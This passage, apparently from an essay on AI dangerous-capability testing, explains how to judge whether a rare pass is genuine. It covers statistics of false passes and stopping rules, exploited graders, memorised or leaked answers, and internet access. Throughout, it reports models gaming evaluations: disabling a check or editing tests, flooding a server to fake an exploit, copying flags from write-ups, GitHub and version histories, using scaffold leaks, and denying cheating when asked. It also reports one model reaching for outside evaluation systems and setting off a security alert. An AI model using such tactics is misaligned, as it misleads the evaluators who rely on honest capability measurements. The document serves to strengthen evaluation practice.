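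The controls need many attempts to be informative. If a model makes $n$ attempts at an impossible task and never passes, the testers can be 95% confident that $e$ is below roughly $3/n$. After 200 attempts without a pass, the limit is about 1.5%. With an $e$ of 1.5%, the formula for one pass in 50 still gives a 43% chance that attempt 50 was false. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a pass, which is practical for short puzzles but much harder for a break-in that runs for hours.

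An impossible cyber task can also be risky to run. AISI once created one by accident when it misconfigured a test. The model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage, but says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Anyone who builds such a task on purpose should expect similar behaviour and isolate the test.

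Another method is to check how many passes are false. METR reports that in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take humans hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Checking passes estimates the chance that a pass is false, which is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, and it requires no assumption about $a$. But it counts only the cheating that reviewers find, so the true share of false passes may be higher.

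The share of passes that are false is easy to confuse with $e$. Suppose reviewers find that 10% of passes are false. If half of all attempts pass, then 5% of attempts are false passes and 45% are genuine, so $e$ is 5 out of 55, or about 9%. If only 2% of attempts pass, the same 10% share gives an $e$ of only about 0.2%. An average share also combines tasks the model passes nearly every time with tasks it passes once, and a lone late pass is probably more likely to be false than the average pass.

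Rates of attempted cheating, such as AISI's figures from July 2026, also differ from the false-pass rate because they include attempts that failed. AISI says it knows of no successful cheating in its published results. A model could try to cheat on every run and still have a false-pass rate of zero if the grader and the systems around it were secure.

### A genuine success with an unknown rate

If the testers confirm that attempt 50 was genuine, then the model did break in, whatever the false-pass rate is. But they still know very little about how often it would succeed.

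If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, and the testers fixed the number of attempts beforehand, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A model at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model at the upper end would have the same chance of succeeding at most once. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

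For one success in 50, the interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%. An attacker who made another 50 attempts would have a 2.5% chance of getting in at the lower rate and would be almost certain to get in at the upper one. Testers who publish only the best single guess, 2%, overstate how precisely they know the rate.

Dismissing such a result as a fluke would be a mistake. A working exploit is a genuine success even if the model would manage it only once in 500 attempts and the testers were lucky to see it. A lucky guess at the password is a false pass, but $e$ already includes the chance of one.

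### Stopping at the first success

Many testers would stop at the first pass, because it seems to show that the model can do the task. If that pass came on attempt $N$, the natural estimate of the success rate, $1/N$, is too high on average, sometimes by a lot.

Take a model with a true success rate of 2%. Once in every 50 such experiments, it succeeds on its first attempt and the testers report 100%. Nearly as often, it succeeds on the second and they report 50%. Late successes can't balance these out, since no estimate can fall below zero. For a true rate $p$, the average of $1/N$ is

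$$\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

For a true rate of 2%, this comes to about 8%, four times the true rate. For a true rate of 10%, it is about 26%. When the true rate is 2%, the estimate is too high in about 63% of experiments, so the problem isn't limited to a few extreme results.

The only estimate based on $N$ that is right on average is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, which is useless in any single case. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and completing them all. They can also continue until a second success and divide 1 by one less than the total number of attempts, which gives an estimate that is right on average.

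Testers should at least record their rule for when to stop. Suppose the only success comes on attempt 50. The upper limit on the success rate is about 11% if they had planned 50 attempts, but about 7% if they had planned to stop at the first success. The transcripts would be identical, so nobody could work out the rule from them afterwards.

The stopping rule affects these estimates of the rate but not the earlier calculation of whether the pass is genuine. That calculation compares how probable the observed failures and pass are under different values of $a$, and those probabilities don't depend on the testers' plans for attempts they never made.

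Long tests are expensive, so testers have reason to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool developed at AISI that decides when to end a test. After each result, it updates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It ends the test once the interval is narrower than a width the testers have chosen, or once further attempts barely narrow it. In trials on public benchmarks, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts with little change in the scores.

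This kind of rule can work poorly for dangerous capabilities, because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval close to zero, and the tool may stop just before a rare success. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that one rare success can be the whole point of a test. When estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop by default treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so the test continues for longer.

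A rough calculation, simpler than the tool's own models, shows how much this could help. If all success rates are treated as equally likely at the start and every attempt fails, the interval narrows to a width of five percentage points after about 80 attempts and one percentage point after about 420. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 80 attempts and a better than 98% chance in 420. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would probably not succeed even once in 420.

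The main trials didn't test this safeguard, because the weakest model in them scored about 5%, well above the level at which the extra caution begins. The savings of 57% to 97% therefore come from tests where rare successes weren't the concern. Pilditch examined the safeguard in a separate analysis.

The tool also measures how often the grader passes the model, not how often the model succeeds. As attempts accumulate, the observed pass rate approaches $a+(1-a)e$, where $a$ is the model's true success rate and $e$ is the fraction of failed attempts that the grader passes. If $a$ is zero and $e$ is 0.5%, a long enough test will give a precise estimate of 0.5% even though the model can't do the task.

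## Grader errors and exploited graders

A grader error occurs when the model tries to do the task and falls short, but the grader misses the fault and passes the work. In grader exploitation, the model passes by satisfying or manipulating the grader without solving the task.

Grader errors and exploited graders can look alike. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) retells an early case from GenProg, a system that wrote code by simulated evolution. When its task was to sort a list, GenProg returned an empty list, which passed because the grader checked only whether the output was in order. It makes little sense to ask whether an evolutionary search meant to cheat, but the question is more useful for a language model because the transcript often shows what the model was trying to do.

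The answer affects what the developer in the example should do next. A grader that lacks a check passes the same faulty work whichever model submits it, so adding the check solves the problem. Exploitation also depends on the model, so a more capable model may exploit a grader that its predecessor couldn't.

### Programs, model judges and rubrics

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven of them, a positive result didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the ability in question.

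One of the clearest errors was in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In some of its tasks, the user requests something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable airline ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. But the grader also accepted an empty reply, so a trivial program that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

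On SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the software-repair benchmark, a submission passes if the repaired program passes a set of tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these tests missed enough unusual cases to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Models have also exploited the tests. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that clearly wouldn't fix the problem in real use. In one task, a bug made an internal check fail under certain conditions, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug. Several models also tried to rewrite the tests, but this never worked because the scoring system restores the originals before grading.

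A model judge is a language model used as a grader. It can assess free text that a simple program couldn't, but its accuracy varies with the subject. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the AI data company Scale AI, reports that judges can also be too generous when they have no reference answer. A model can exploit a judge by addressing it directly in the submission, for example by telling it to award full marks.

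In a biomedical example from the audit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to look up a clinical trial and use its start date in a calculation. It found the required malaria trial but used the start date of another trial, which it had noted was "fundamentally an Ebola diagnostic study". The answer still got full credit, either because the answer key contained the same mistake or because the grader didn't check which trial the date came from. Luo and colleagues classed the pass as cheating because the model had noticed the mismatch. That is debatable, since their account doesn't show that the model knew the wrong date would pass. The task was harmless, but the same failure in a test of dangerous biology could credit a model with knowledge of the wrong disease.

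Testers in biology and chemistry often can't carry out the procedure a model proposes, so they ask experts to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Suppose a question asks why a harmless bacterial culture failed to grow, and the rubric gives a point for naming a spoiled nutrient medium. An answer that lists 20 possible causes, including the medium, gets the point even if the model couldn't identify the right one. This is a grader error if the model listed the causes to be thorough, and exploitation if it listed them to match whatever was on the rubric. Zhu and colleagues warn that the same trick can work on programs that grade an answer by searching it for the right words. An expert may also leave a step out of the rubric because it seems too obvious to mention, and then an answer that omits the step can get full marks even though it would fail in the laboratory.

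### CVE-Bench and the wrong way to stop a server

The grader in the example checks for a flag, but a cyber test can also check for damage. *CVE-Bench* (2025) consists of web applications with real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs). An agent must cause one of eight effects, such as making the application unavailable, changing its database or logging in as an administrator. The grader keeps checking the server and records a pass when it detects the effect.

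This method lets one grader handle any exploit the agent might write, but the effect it checks for can have other causes. CAISI found this problem when it searched its own test records for cheating. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a specially formatted request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a pass.

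The pass is almost no evidence that GPT-4o could write the exploit. GPT-4o took the server offline by flooding it. An attacker with that goal might not care about the method, but flooding an unprotected practice server takes little skill, and many public websites have defences against it. CAISI calls this "grader gaming", but the pass is false even if the model only took the easiest route to the effect that the instructions described.

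CAISI used a private version of the benchmark, with some of the public tasks and some extra ones. Across 15 tasks, at least five models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability. In several tasks, more than one model found the same loophole. Several models may therefore pass the same difficult task because they found the same fault in the test, and testers may mistake this agreement for confirmation.

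The benchmark's developers had found similar loopholes. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the two main repairs. One of them involved three tasks in which the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it. An agent based on GPT-4o kept passing one of these tasks, which surprised the developers because the task was complex and the model fairly weak. They found that the agent had contacted the server itself, so they set the server to accept traffic only from the web application. Success rates then fell by up to 10%.

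The other repair affected nine tasks on SQL injection, an attack that slips commands to a database through a web application. In these tasks, the attacker makes the database pause and works out its contents from the delays. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command. But a database can log a command without running it, because it skips the second half of a condition when the first half is false. The grader would therefore pass a failed attempt, whether it was honest or deliberately faked. The developers now require the agent to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

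Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that applying their checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33% in absolute terms. This figure appears to be the 32.5% drop, rounded up. It probably describes how far the worst-affected agent's results on the SQL injection tasks were inflated, rather than a change in the benchmark's overall score, because changing nine of the 40 tasks could lower that score by at most 22.5 points.

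A repair helps only if testers use the new version. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, taken from the model's February 2026 system card. OpenAI obtained that score on 34 tasks from version 1.0, months after CAISI had written about the update. Most of the passes may well have been genuine, but nobody can tell from the score how many used the old loopholes. Version 2.1 later tightened the grading again, so that an agent has to run code on the server and no longer succeeds by uploading a file of its choice.

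### How often models exploit graders

In a well-known early measurement, cited by Luo and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of attempts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. One possible reason is that the model could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 40, and ImpossibleBench also found that the same model's rate varied widely with the tasks.

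Luo and colleagues' own audit, from September 2026, covers much newer models. They examined 3,810 passes from 29 combinations of model and benchmark, and gave each pass one of three labels:

- **Legitimate:** the solution reflects the ability that the task was meant to test.
- **Unearned:** it doesn't, but there is too little evidence that the agent cheated.
- **Unearned violation:** the transcript shows a concrete way of cheating, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

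In one unearned pass, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. It failed all seven rubric items about location and still got full credit. In one violation, an agent made up a constant that made its calculated result start with the same six characters as the correct answer. The user had revealed those characters.

Labeling starts with a simple program that scans each transcript for warning signs, such as a search through a project's version history. A language model then reads the transcript and chooses a label, and a second judge challenges it. If the first judge called the pass legitimate, the second tries to establish a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge called the pass unearned, the second sees the verdict and the reasoning, and tests whether the evidence holds up. When the two disagree, another model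 decides. Disagreements changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

Two of the researchers checked the automatic labels by independently labelling only 39 transcripts. They agreed on 31, and one was consistently harsher than the other. The automatic labels matched theirs in all 31 cases, but this is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. The transcripts the two researchers agreed on are also likely to be the easy ones.

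The largest changes between models were on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 (4%) |

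The violation rate rose steeply in both companies' models and then fell in the newest ones. In the OpenAI rows, the kind of false pass also changed. GPT-5.1 Codex had a substantial share of unearned passes but almost none with proof of cheating, while nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's unearned passes were violations. Fixing only the weak checks that the older model ran into would have left a tester badly prepared for the newer one.

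Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. When a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve, it fails the task, which then drops out of the comparison. This accounts for only a small part of the fall in the violation rate, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

A more serious limitation is that Luo and colleagues used existing test runs and didn't match their configurations. Some runs may have let agents reach the internet or the project's version history when others didn't. In most of their violations, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used this kind of access to copy the official fix from the version history. Across all five benchmarks, such copying fell from 33 cases with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may have become more honest, or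 the testers may have blocked the access. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the drop to better alignment.

The audit therefore measures the use of leaked answers more than the manipulation of graders. SWE-bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 tasks with violations, counting each model's tasks separately. No model's violation rate exceeded 13% on the other four benchmarks. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows aren't comparable, because the two companies' models ran in different scaffolds and attempted different numbers of tasks.

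The rate of exploits in ordinary runs is also a poor guide to how many graders models could exploit. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without solving them. The models couldn't see the graders' code, yet they found a working exploit for 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found one for 47 of 89 tasks. A model judge decided which passes were exploits, and the researchers found no false alarms in the 49 tasks they checked by hand.

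By comparison, Luo and colleagues found violations on between 0% and 13% of passed tasks in the next version of Terminal-Bench, where nobody had told the models to cheat. So models seem to leave many loopholes unused. They may exploit more of them in tests of dangerous capabilities, because elicitation often means pressing a model to reach its goal, and the ImpossibleBench results showed that instructions strongly affect cheating.

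### Tests that the model can't see

Testers can hide some tests from the agent and run them on its final submission. A program that merely stores the expected answers to the visible tests should then fail.

Gabor and colleagues examined how well this works. They gave three coding agents from 2025 154 hard programming problems and put the visible tests in a folder that the agents could read and edit. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A person then reviewed every submission that the hidden tests or other automatic checks flagged.

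Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks. Three more used a rule of thumb that worked only for some inputs, such as always answering 0 for large numbers because 0 was usually right. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A tester who treated every hidden-test failure as cheating would have wrongly accused those four. The hidden tests were still a good check on whether a pass was genuine, because a program that misses a case hasn't fully solved the problem. A slow but correct program has solved it only if speed wasn't one of the test's conditions.

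Hidden tests also let some bad work through. Three submissions from Anthropic's Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, with a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem. The researchers had picked the hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets had the same gaps.

In another case, Google's Gemini agent edited the testing program to remove its time limit, which Gabor and colleagues count as reward hacking. But the agent's solution was correct and passed the original tests. Tampering is a good reason to distrust a pass, but testers still have to check whether the model solved the task.

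A grader that is too strict can also lead to exploitation. In nine of the 154 problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers or contained a mistake. OpenAI's Codex agent stored expected answers in its program on four of these nine, but only one of the other 145. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result makes sense because an agent with a correct answer that keeps failing has few other ways to pass.

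Model judges did better than hidden tests in this study. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But the whole dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases, and short programming puzzles are probably easier to judge than long cyber attacks. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's monitor for GPT-5 missed 16.7% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 4.6%.

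### When a repair leaves another way in

Replaying a recorded exploit can confirm that a repair to the test blocks it, but finding other exploits may take new attempts, as Luo and colleagues found in one software task. An earlier agent had opened the official solution in the project's version history. A repair blocked this, and the replay failed as intended. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and when the researchers ran new attempts, one of seven agents found it. After they removed the copy, four new attempts produced one legitimate pass, and none reached the protected material.

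They call the first condition *route closure*, meaning that the recorded exploit no longer works. The second, *empirical channel closure*, means that no new attempt reaches the protected information by any route. Trust in a pass depends on the second condition, but it holds only for the models and number of attempts tested, so a stronger model might find another route.

In another task, an agent had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot, and three models had downloaded the answer from three different places. Blocking individual addresses would not have worked, so the researchers cut off outside internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Only Fable 5 passed, once, and the judges found that it had done the work. Without that pass, the researchers would have considered the shortcut closed but wouldn't have approved the task for reuse, because they would have had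 no evidence that an honest agent could still pass. Both tasks involved leaked answers, but the same reasoning applies to exploited graders. Zeng and colleagues found three unrelated ways to fool the grader in a single task.

Their solution is to attack a grader repeatedly before anyone relies on it. They first move the grader to a separate machine that receives only the files it needs to score. One model then searches for exploits and another repairs the grader, and after each repair the search starts again. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate as an attacker fell from 70% of attempts to 12%. When it could read the grader's code, the rate fell only from 99% to 63%, so even a heavily repaired grader wasn't safe from a strong model that knew how it worked. For *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find and fix vulnerabilities, panels of model judges and human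 reviewers shaped the graders while they were being built, so that they would reject incomplete repairs and memorised fixes.

Repairing a grader can also make it reject honest solutions. Honest attempts by Opus 5 passed 93% of the time under the original graders, 91% under graders repaired with Zeng and colleagues' safeguards against this problem, and 71% under graders repaired without them. In one task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 honest solutions that they had saved, but rejected a new one because it needed a file that the repair had excluded.

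A grader that rejects valid solutions makes a programming benchmark's score too low. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the same error could hide the ability the testers are looking for, especially if the model succeeds only once in 50 attempts and by a route nobody expected. Testers who tighten a grader after a suspicious pass should therefore confirm that it still accepts a known working exploit, preferably several that work in different ways.

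## Answers and help from outside the model

A grader can work correctly and still pass an attempt that reveals little about the model. In attempt 50, the submitted string matches the flag, which is all the grader checks. The testers also need to know how the model got the string. It may have seen the answer in training, found it during the attempt, or had help from a person.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) distinguishes contamination, in which a model memorises benchmark data during training, from retrieval of an existing solution during the test. The terms are confusing because CAISI calls a solution leak "solution contamination". Memorisation and retrieval need different remedies, since cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up an answer but does nothing about what it already remembers.

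### Write-ups in the training data

When a hacking contest ends, competitors publish write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge, and many include the flag. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may well include some of these write-ups. Test builders like to use old contest challenges because somebody has already solved them. NYU CTF Bench, a widely used benchmark, draws on contests from 2017 to 2023. Another benchmark, Cybench, takes its 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024.

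A model can have memorized the flag itself or the steps to reach it. Testers can rule out a memorized flag by generating a new random string for every attempt. If the developer in the example did this, the model can't have recited the 32 characters from memory, but it could still have memorized the steps of the break-in.

*how not to test llm models* (theartificialq, 2026) describes a security researcher's comparison of models on retired practice machines from Hack The Box, a hacking training site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned the network, recognised the machine from its training, and wrote a plan based on the attack path it remembered instead of looking for one. The researcher threw out his results.

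This is one person's anecdote, and it is unusually clear because the model wrote down that it knew the machine. Without such a remark, the only sign of prior knowledge may be that the model skips exploration, goes straight to the right page of the web application, and succeeds with the first exploit it tries. A skilled attacker who has seen many similar flaws might do the same, so a direct route is a reason to look further but doesn't prove the model knew the machine.

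It's also debatable whether a remembered method makes a pass false, since human hackers rely on memory too. As with unexpected routes, the question is whether the method would work on the other targets that the claim covers. A model that remembers how to exploit a flaw in some popular software can probably break into any server that still runs the vulnerable version, which is a real danger. But remembering that a particular practice machine has a password in a particular folder doesn't help it anywhere else.

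### Tests for memorised answers, and where they fail

The simplest check is whether the task first appeared after the model's training data ends. If it did, the model can't have memorised the solution. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses recent tasks for this reason. Nearly half of them came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

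Contest dates no longer provide that protection on any Cybench task for today's models, because developers trained them long after those contests ended. Even when a task is newer than a model's training data, the model may have seen a similar one. Contest organisers reuse ideas, so a challenge from last week may have the same flaw as one from 2019.

Lee and colleagues tested three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in five live competitions in 2025. With a shared team account, one agent's success could have marked a challenge as solved for the others, so their software kept a separate record for each agent. It sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, which kept the effect on the competition small.

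The models solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have influenced the gap. The live contests could also have been harder, and comparing two different sets of challenges can't separate these explanations. Competitors also publish write-ups when a live contest ends, so testers who get a surprising pass on the last day can't rerun the challenge a month later under the same conditions.

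Evaluators can also change the task and see whether the model still solves it. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that rewrites the program in a challenge without changing what it does. The tool can rename everything, insert useless loops, functions, conditions and comments, or scramble the code. After each change, it runs a known solution to confirm that the challenge is still solvable. They applied the tool to 16 fairly easy challenges and tested 13 model configurations five times on each version.

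| Change to the program | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everything renamed, comments added | 96.1% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| The same four additions, with everything renamed | 55.7% |
| Code scrambled with an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

The top row makes it unlikely that the models were merely matching familiar names in the code. But I don't think these results show much about whether the models had memorised methods. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately kept the exploit strategy the same in every version, so a model that had memorised it could apply it to all of them. The drop in the lower rows doesn't necessarily mean that the models had been relying on memory, because scrambled code is harder for anyone to read. The models made many more tool calls on the heavily altered versions, as expected if the task had become harder.

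A more revealing variant would break the published exploit and leave another way in. A model that keeps repeating the published steps after they stop working is probably reciting them. However, the new route may be harder than the old one, so a model could fail the variant even if its original success was genuine.

Testers can also check directly whether a model has memorized answers. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes researchers who suspected that their high scores on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of beginner challenges, came from contamination. They gave their agent 12 turns to submit flags without solving the tasks. For task 16, it produced a real flag from the benchmark, but the flag belonged to task 54. The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, though they still believed that most of their improvement was genuine.

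A result like this shows that the model has seen some of the answers, but not that memory produced any particular pass. In this case, the recited flag would have failed. The absence of a recited flag is even weaker evidence about whether memory helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the practice machine only after scanning it, and a model asked for the solution before the scan might have been unable to give it.

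A correct guess can also look like recall in a probe when flags are readable phrases, such as the Cybench flag that contains "mistakes-off-the-page". CAISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to guess Cybench flags by combining words or clues from the task description. None guessed correctly, but a correct guess is possible. Using 32 random characters as the flag would remove this concern.

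Lee and colleagues also told the agent not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge. The success rate fell from 14.4% to 9.4% with GPT-4.1 and from 12.8% to 10.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across both models, the number of solved problems fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They took the drop as a sign that a significant part of the original score came from contamination.

I'm less convinced. The instruction told the agent to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge" and rely on its own reasoning, but everything a language model knows about security is pre-trained knowledge. The agent may have lost some successes because it was trying to obey. An agent that didn't obey, or couldn't tell which of its ideas came from a write-up, would have kept its contaminated successes. The numbers are also small, and if the two runs were independent samples, a gap of 14 or more problems in either direction would arise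 by chance about one time in ten.

A target that has never been public is better than any of these checks, and theartificialq ends up recommending that testers build their own. If the developer in the example wrote its web application in-house and never published it, no write-up exists, and the remaining worry is that the testers copied the flaw from a well-known tutorial. The developer also has to keep the target private afterwards, because a published transcript of a successful attempt is itself a write-up. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, or make them harder to scrape, to keep them out of training data.

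### Answers the model finds during the attempt

When CAISI searched its past runs of Cybench, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge using an answer from the web, and one in which OpenAI's earlier o3 had done so. In one example CAISI gives, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for "HTB", the letters that begin flags in the competition the challenge came from, and submitted the string it found. CAISI found no such case among the other models, which included Anthropic's Opus 4 and two DeepSeek models.

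These cases are rare. Hamin and Edelman put successful cheating at 0.3% or more of CAISI's Cybench records. Even that rate would matter for a lone pass. If a test had a false-pass rate of 0.3%, the earlier formula would make one pass in 50 about 13% likely to be false from leaks alone. The 0.3% is also an average over many models, most of which were never caught doing this, so GPT-5's rate was presumably higher.

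The answer can also leak from the test machine itself, so an agent doesn't need the internet to get it. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file that included it by accident. In the developer's test, the equivalent might be a backup of the target left on the attacking machine, or a settings file that the scaffold uses to pass the flag to the grader.

A secret in a leftover file is sometimes an intended part of the task rather than a leak. Zhang and colleagues describe a Cybench task called MOTP, in which the agent must get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. The username and password are in the files the agent receives at the start, and noticing them is part of the challenge. Those files also contain a dummy flag, and the real one exists only on the server. To judge a leftover file, testers therefore have to know what the task's designer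 meant the model to find.

Open web access can inflate a score by letting an agent find published answers. Lee and colleagues added a search tool to D-CIPHER, an existing hacking agent, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They then read the logs and found 71 cases of cheating. The agent had copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a published write-up in the other eight.

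In the oddest case, the agent got the flag without searching for write-ups. It installed a software package published for users of the benchmark, requested the challenge from it by name, and printed the flag. The package gave access to every challenge's flag.

If the percentages cover three models on 180 challenges each, web access added about 62 successes, fewer than the 71 cheating cases. This doesn't prove that all of the improvement was false, since the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway, but it leaves little reason to think the search tool made the agent better at hacking. The set-up pushed the agent towards the web by starting every challenge with a search. Lee and colleagues defend this by saying that human competitors also begin by looking up the type of flaw and the known techniques. But an agent attempting a 2018 challenge finds the answer itself, not just the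 general advice that a human competitor finds during a live contest.

### Why a new task can still leak

CAISI points out that a task published after a model's training ended isn't safe from leaked answers, because the model may still have internet access. Someone may post a solution the day after the task appears, and an agent with a search tool can read it the same day.

When theartificialq gave up on retired machines, he switched to ones that Hack The Box had published after the models' release, and the scores looked even better. Then he noticed that GPT-5.3 Codex, after an hour without finding anything, had started searching online for write-ups. In an attempt like this, the hour of failure would make a late success look impressive, even if the solution came from a write-up.

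Blocking most of the web may not be enough. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* reports that in August 2026, during a cyber test meant to be closed, Moonshot's Kimi K3 could still reach the code-hosting site GitHub and copied the answer from the benchmark's public repository.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe how agents looked for answers in new places as old ones were blocked. At Poolside, the company where they work, a coding model had gained 20% on a software-repair benchmark over a weekend. It had been copying fixes from the projects' version histories. When the researchers removed those fixes, agents looked for them on GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and software package registries, though some of these attempts failed.

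A leak usually leaves a clearer trace than a memorized answer, because the model has to issue a command to open the file or fetch the page. Testers who reuse a published challenge can also put a new flag on the target. If a model then submits the old flag, it has copied or remembered it, and the grader rejects the submission. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the grader would probably have rejected the 63 copied flags this way, but not the eight attempts that used a write-up, since following a write-up's steps leads to whatever flag is on the machine.

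Testers can check whether a success depended on the web by running the task again with no outside access. Success offline shows that the model didn't need the web, but failure is ambiguous because the model may have lost access to something it was allowed to use.

Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace these checks. AISI reports that searching online for solutions was a common way models tried to cheat in its cyber tests, and that they didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked. Even when they described what they had done, they often said it was allowed.

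### What testers lose by cutting off the internet

Attackers have the internet, so a test without it could miss a real ability. CAISI found that agents in its own tests most often used the internet to install software. In cyber tests, agents also read documentation and short reference guides, and on some cryptography challenges they used FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their known prime factors. A human attacker would do all of these things, and an agent that can't install a standard tool might fail for reasons unrelated to its skill.

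An attacker who targets a real company has no write-up of how to break into that company's server. A realistic test would therefore give the model internet access without access to the answers, and CAISI tries to approximate this. It now runs its coding tests fully offline, and in cyber tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites.

I think the package exception is the weak point. Lee and colleagues' agent got its flag by installing a package, and in one of the Poolside examples an agent tried to download another release of the program it was supposed to repair. Testers could close this gap by offering only packages they have checked, but an agent that needs a legitimate tool not on the list would then fail.

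Some tasks can't run offline, such as one Adams and colleagues mention that requires the agent to download a YouTube video. They also describe a case that no rule about lookups can settle. An agent had to work out how a compiled program worked and re-create it in source code. While looking for similar problems, it found smallpt, a small image-rendering program, on its author's website. Smallpt resembled the solution but wasn't the solution itself. Programmers often adapt existing work, and Adams and colleagues say that one can't dismiss this outright as cheating. The same applies to a hacking agent that adapts published attack code to a new server.

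Clear instructions don't reliably prevent copying. At Poolside, an instruction not to use online solutions reduced copying but didn't end it. CAISI admits that it had never told models not to look up Cybench flags. A flag copied from a write-up is a false pass even if nobody had forbidden it, though whether the model broke a rule matters for judging its behaviour.

### Scaffolds that supply the answer

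Sometimes a model doesn't have to look for the answer because its own scaffold supplies it. DebugML, a research group that examined cheating on agent benchmarks, reported that this happened in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) results for USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Many scaffolds keep a store of worked examples and add the ones most similar to the current problem to the model's instructions. If the store includes the test problems, the closest match to each one is the problem itself, with its solution attached. The developer in the example could make the same mistake by letting its scaffold save notes from earlier attempts, or by loading it with internal documents that happen to describe the practice server.

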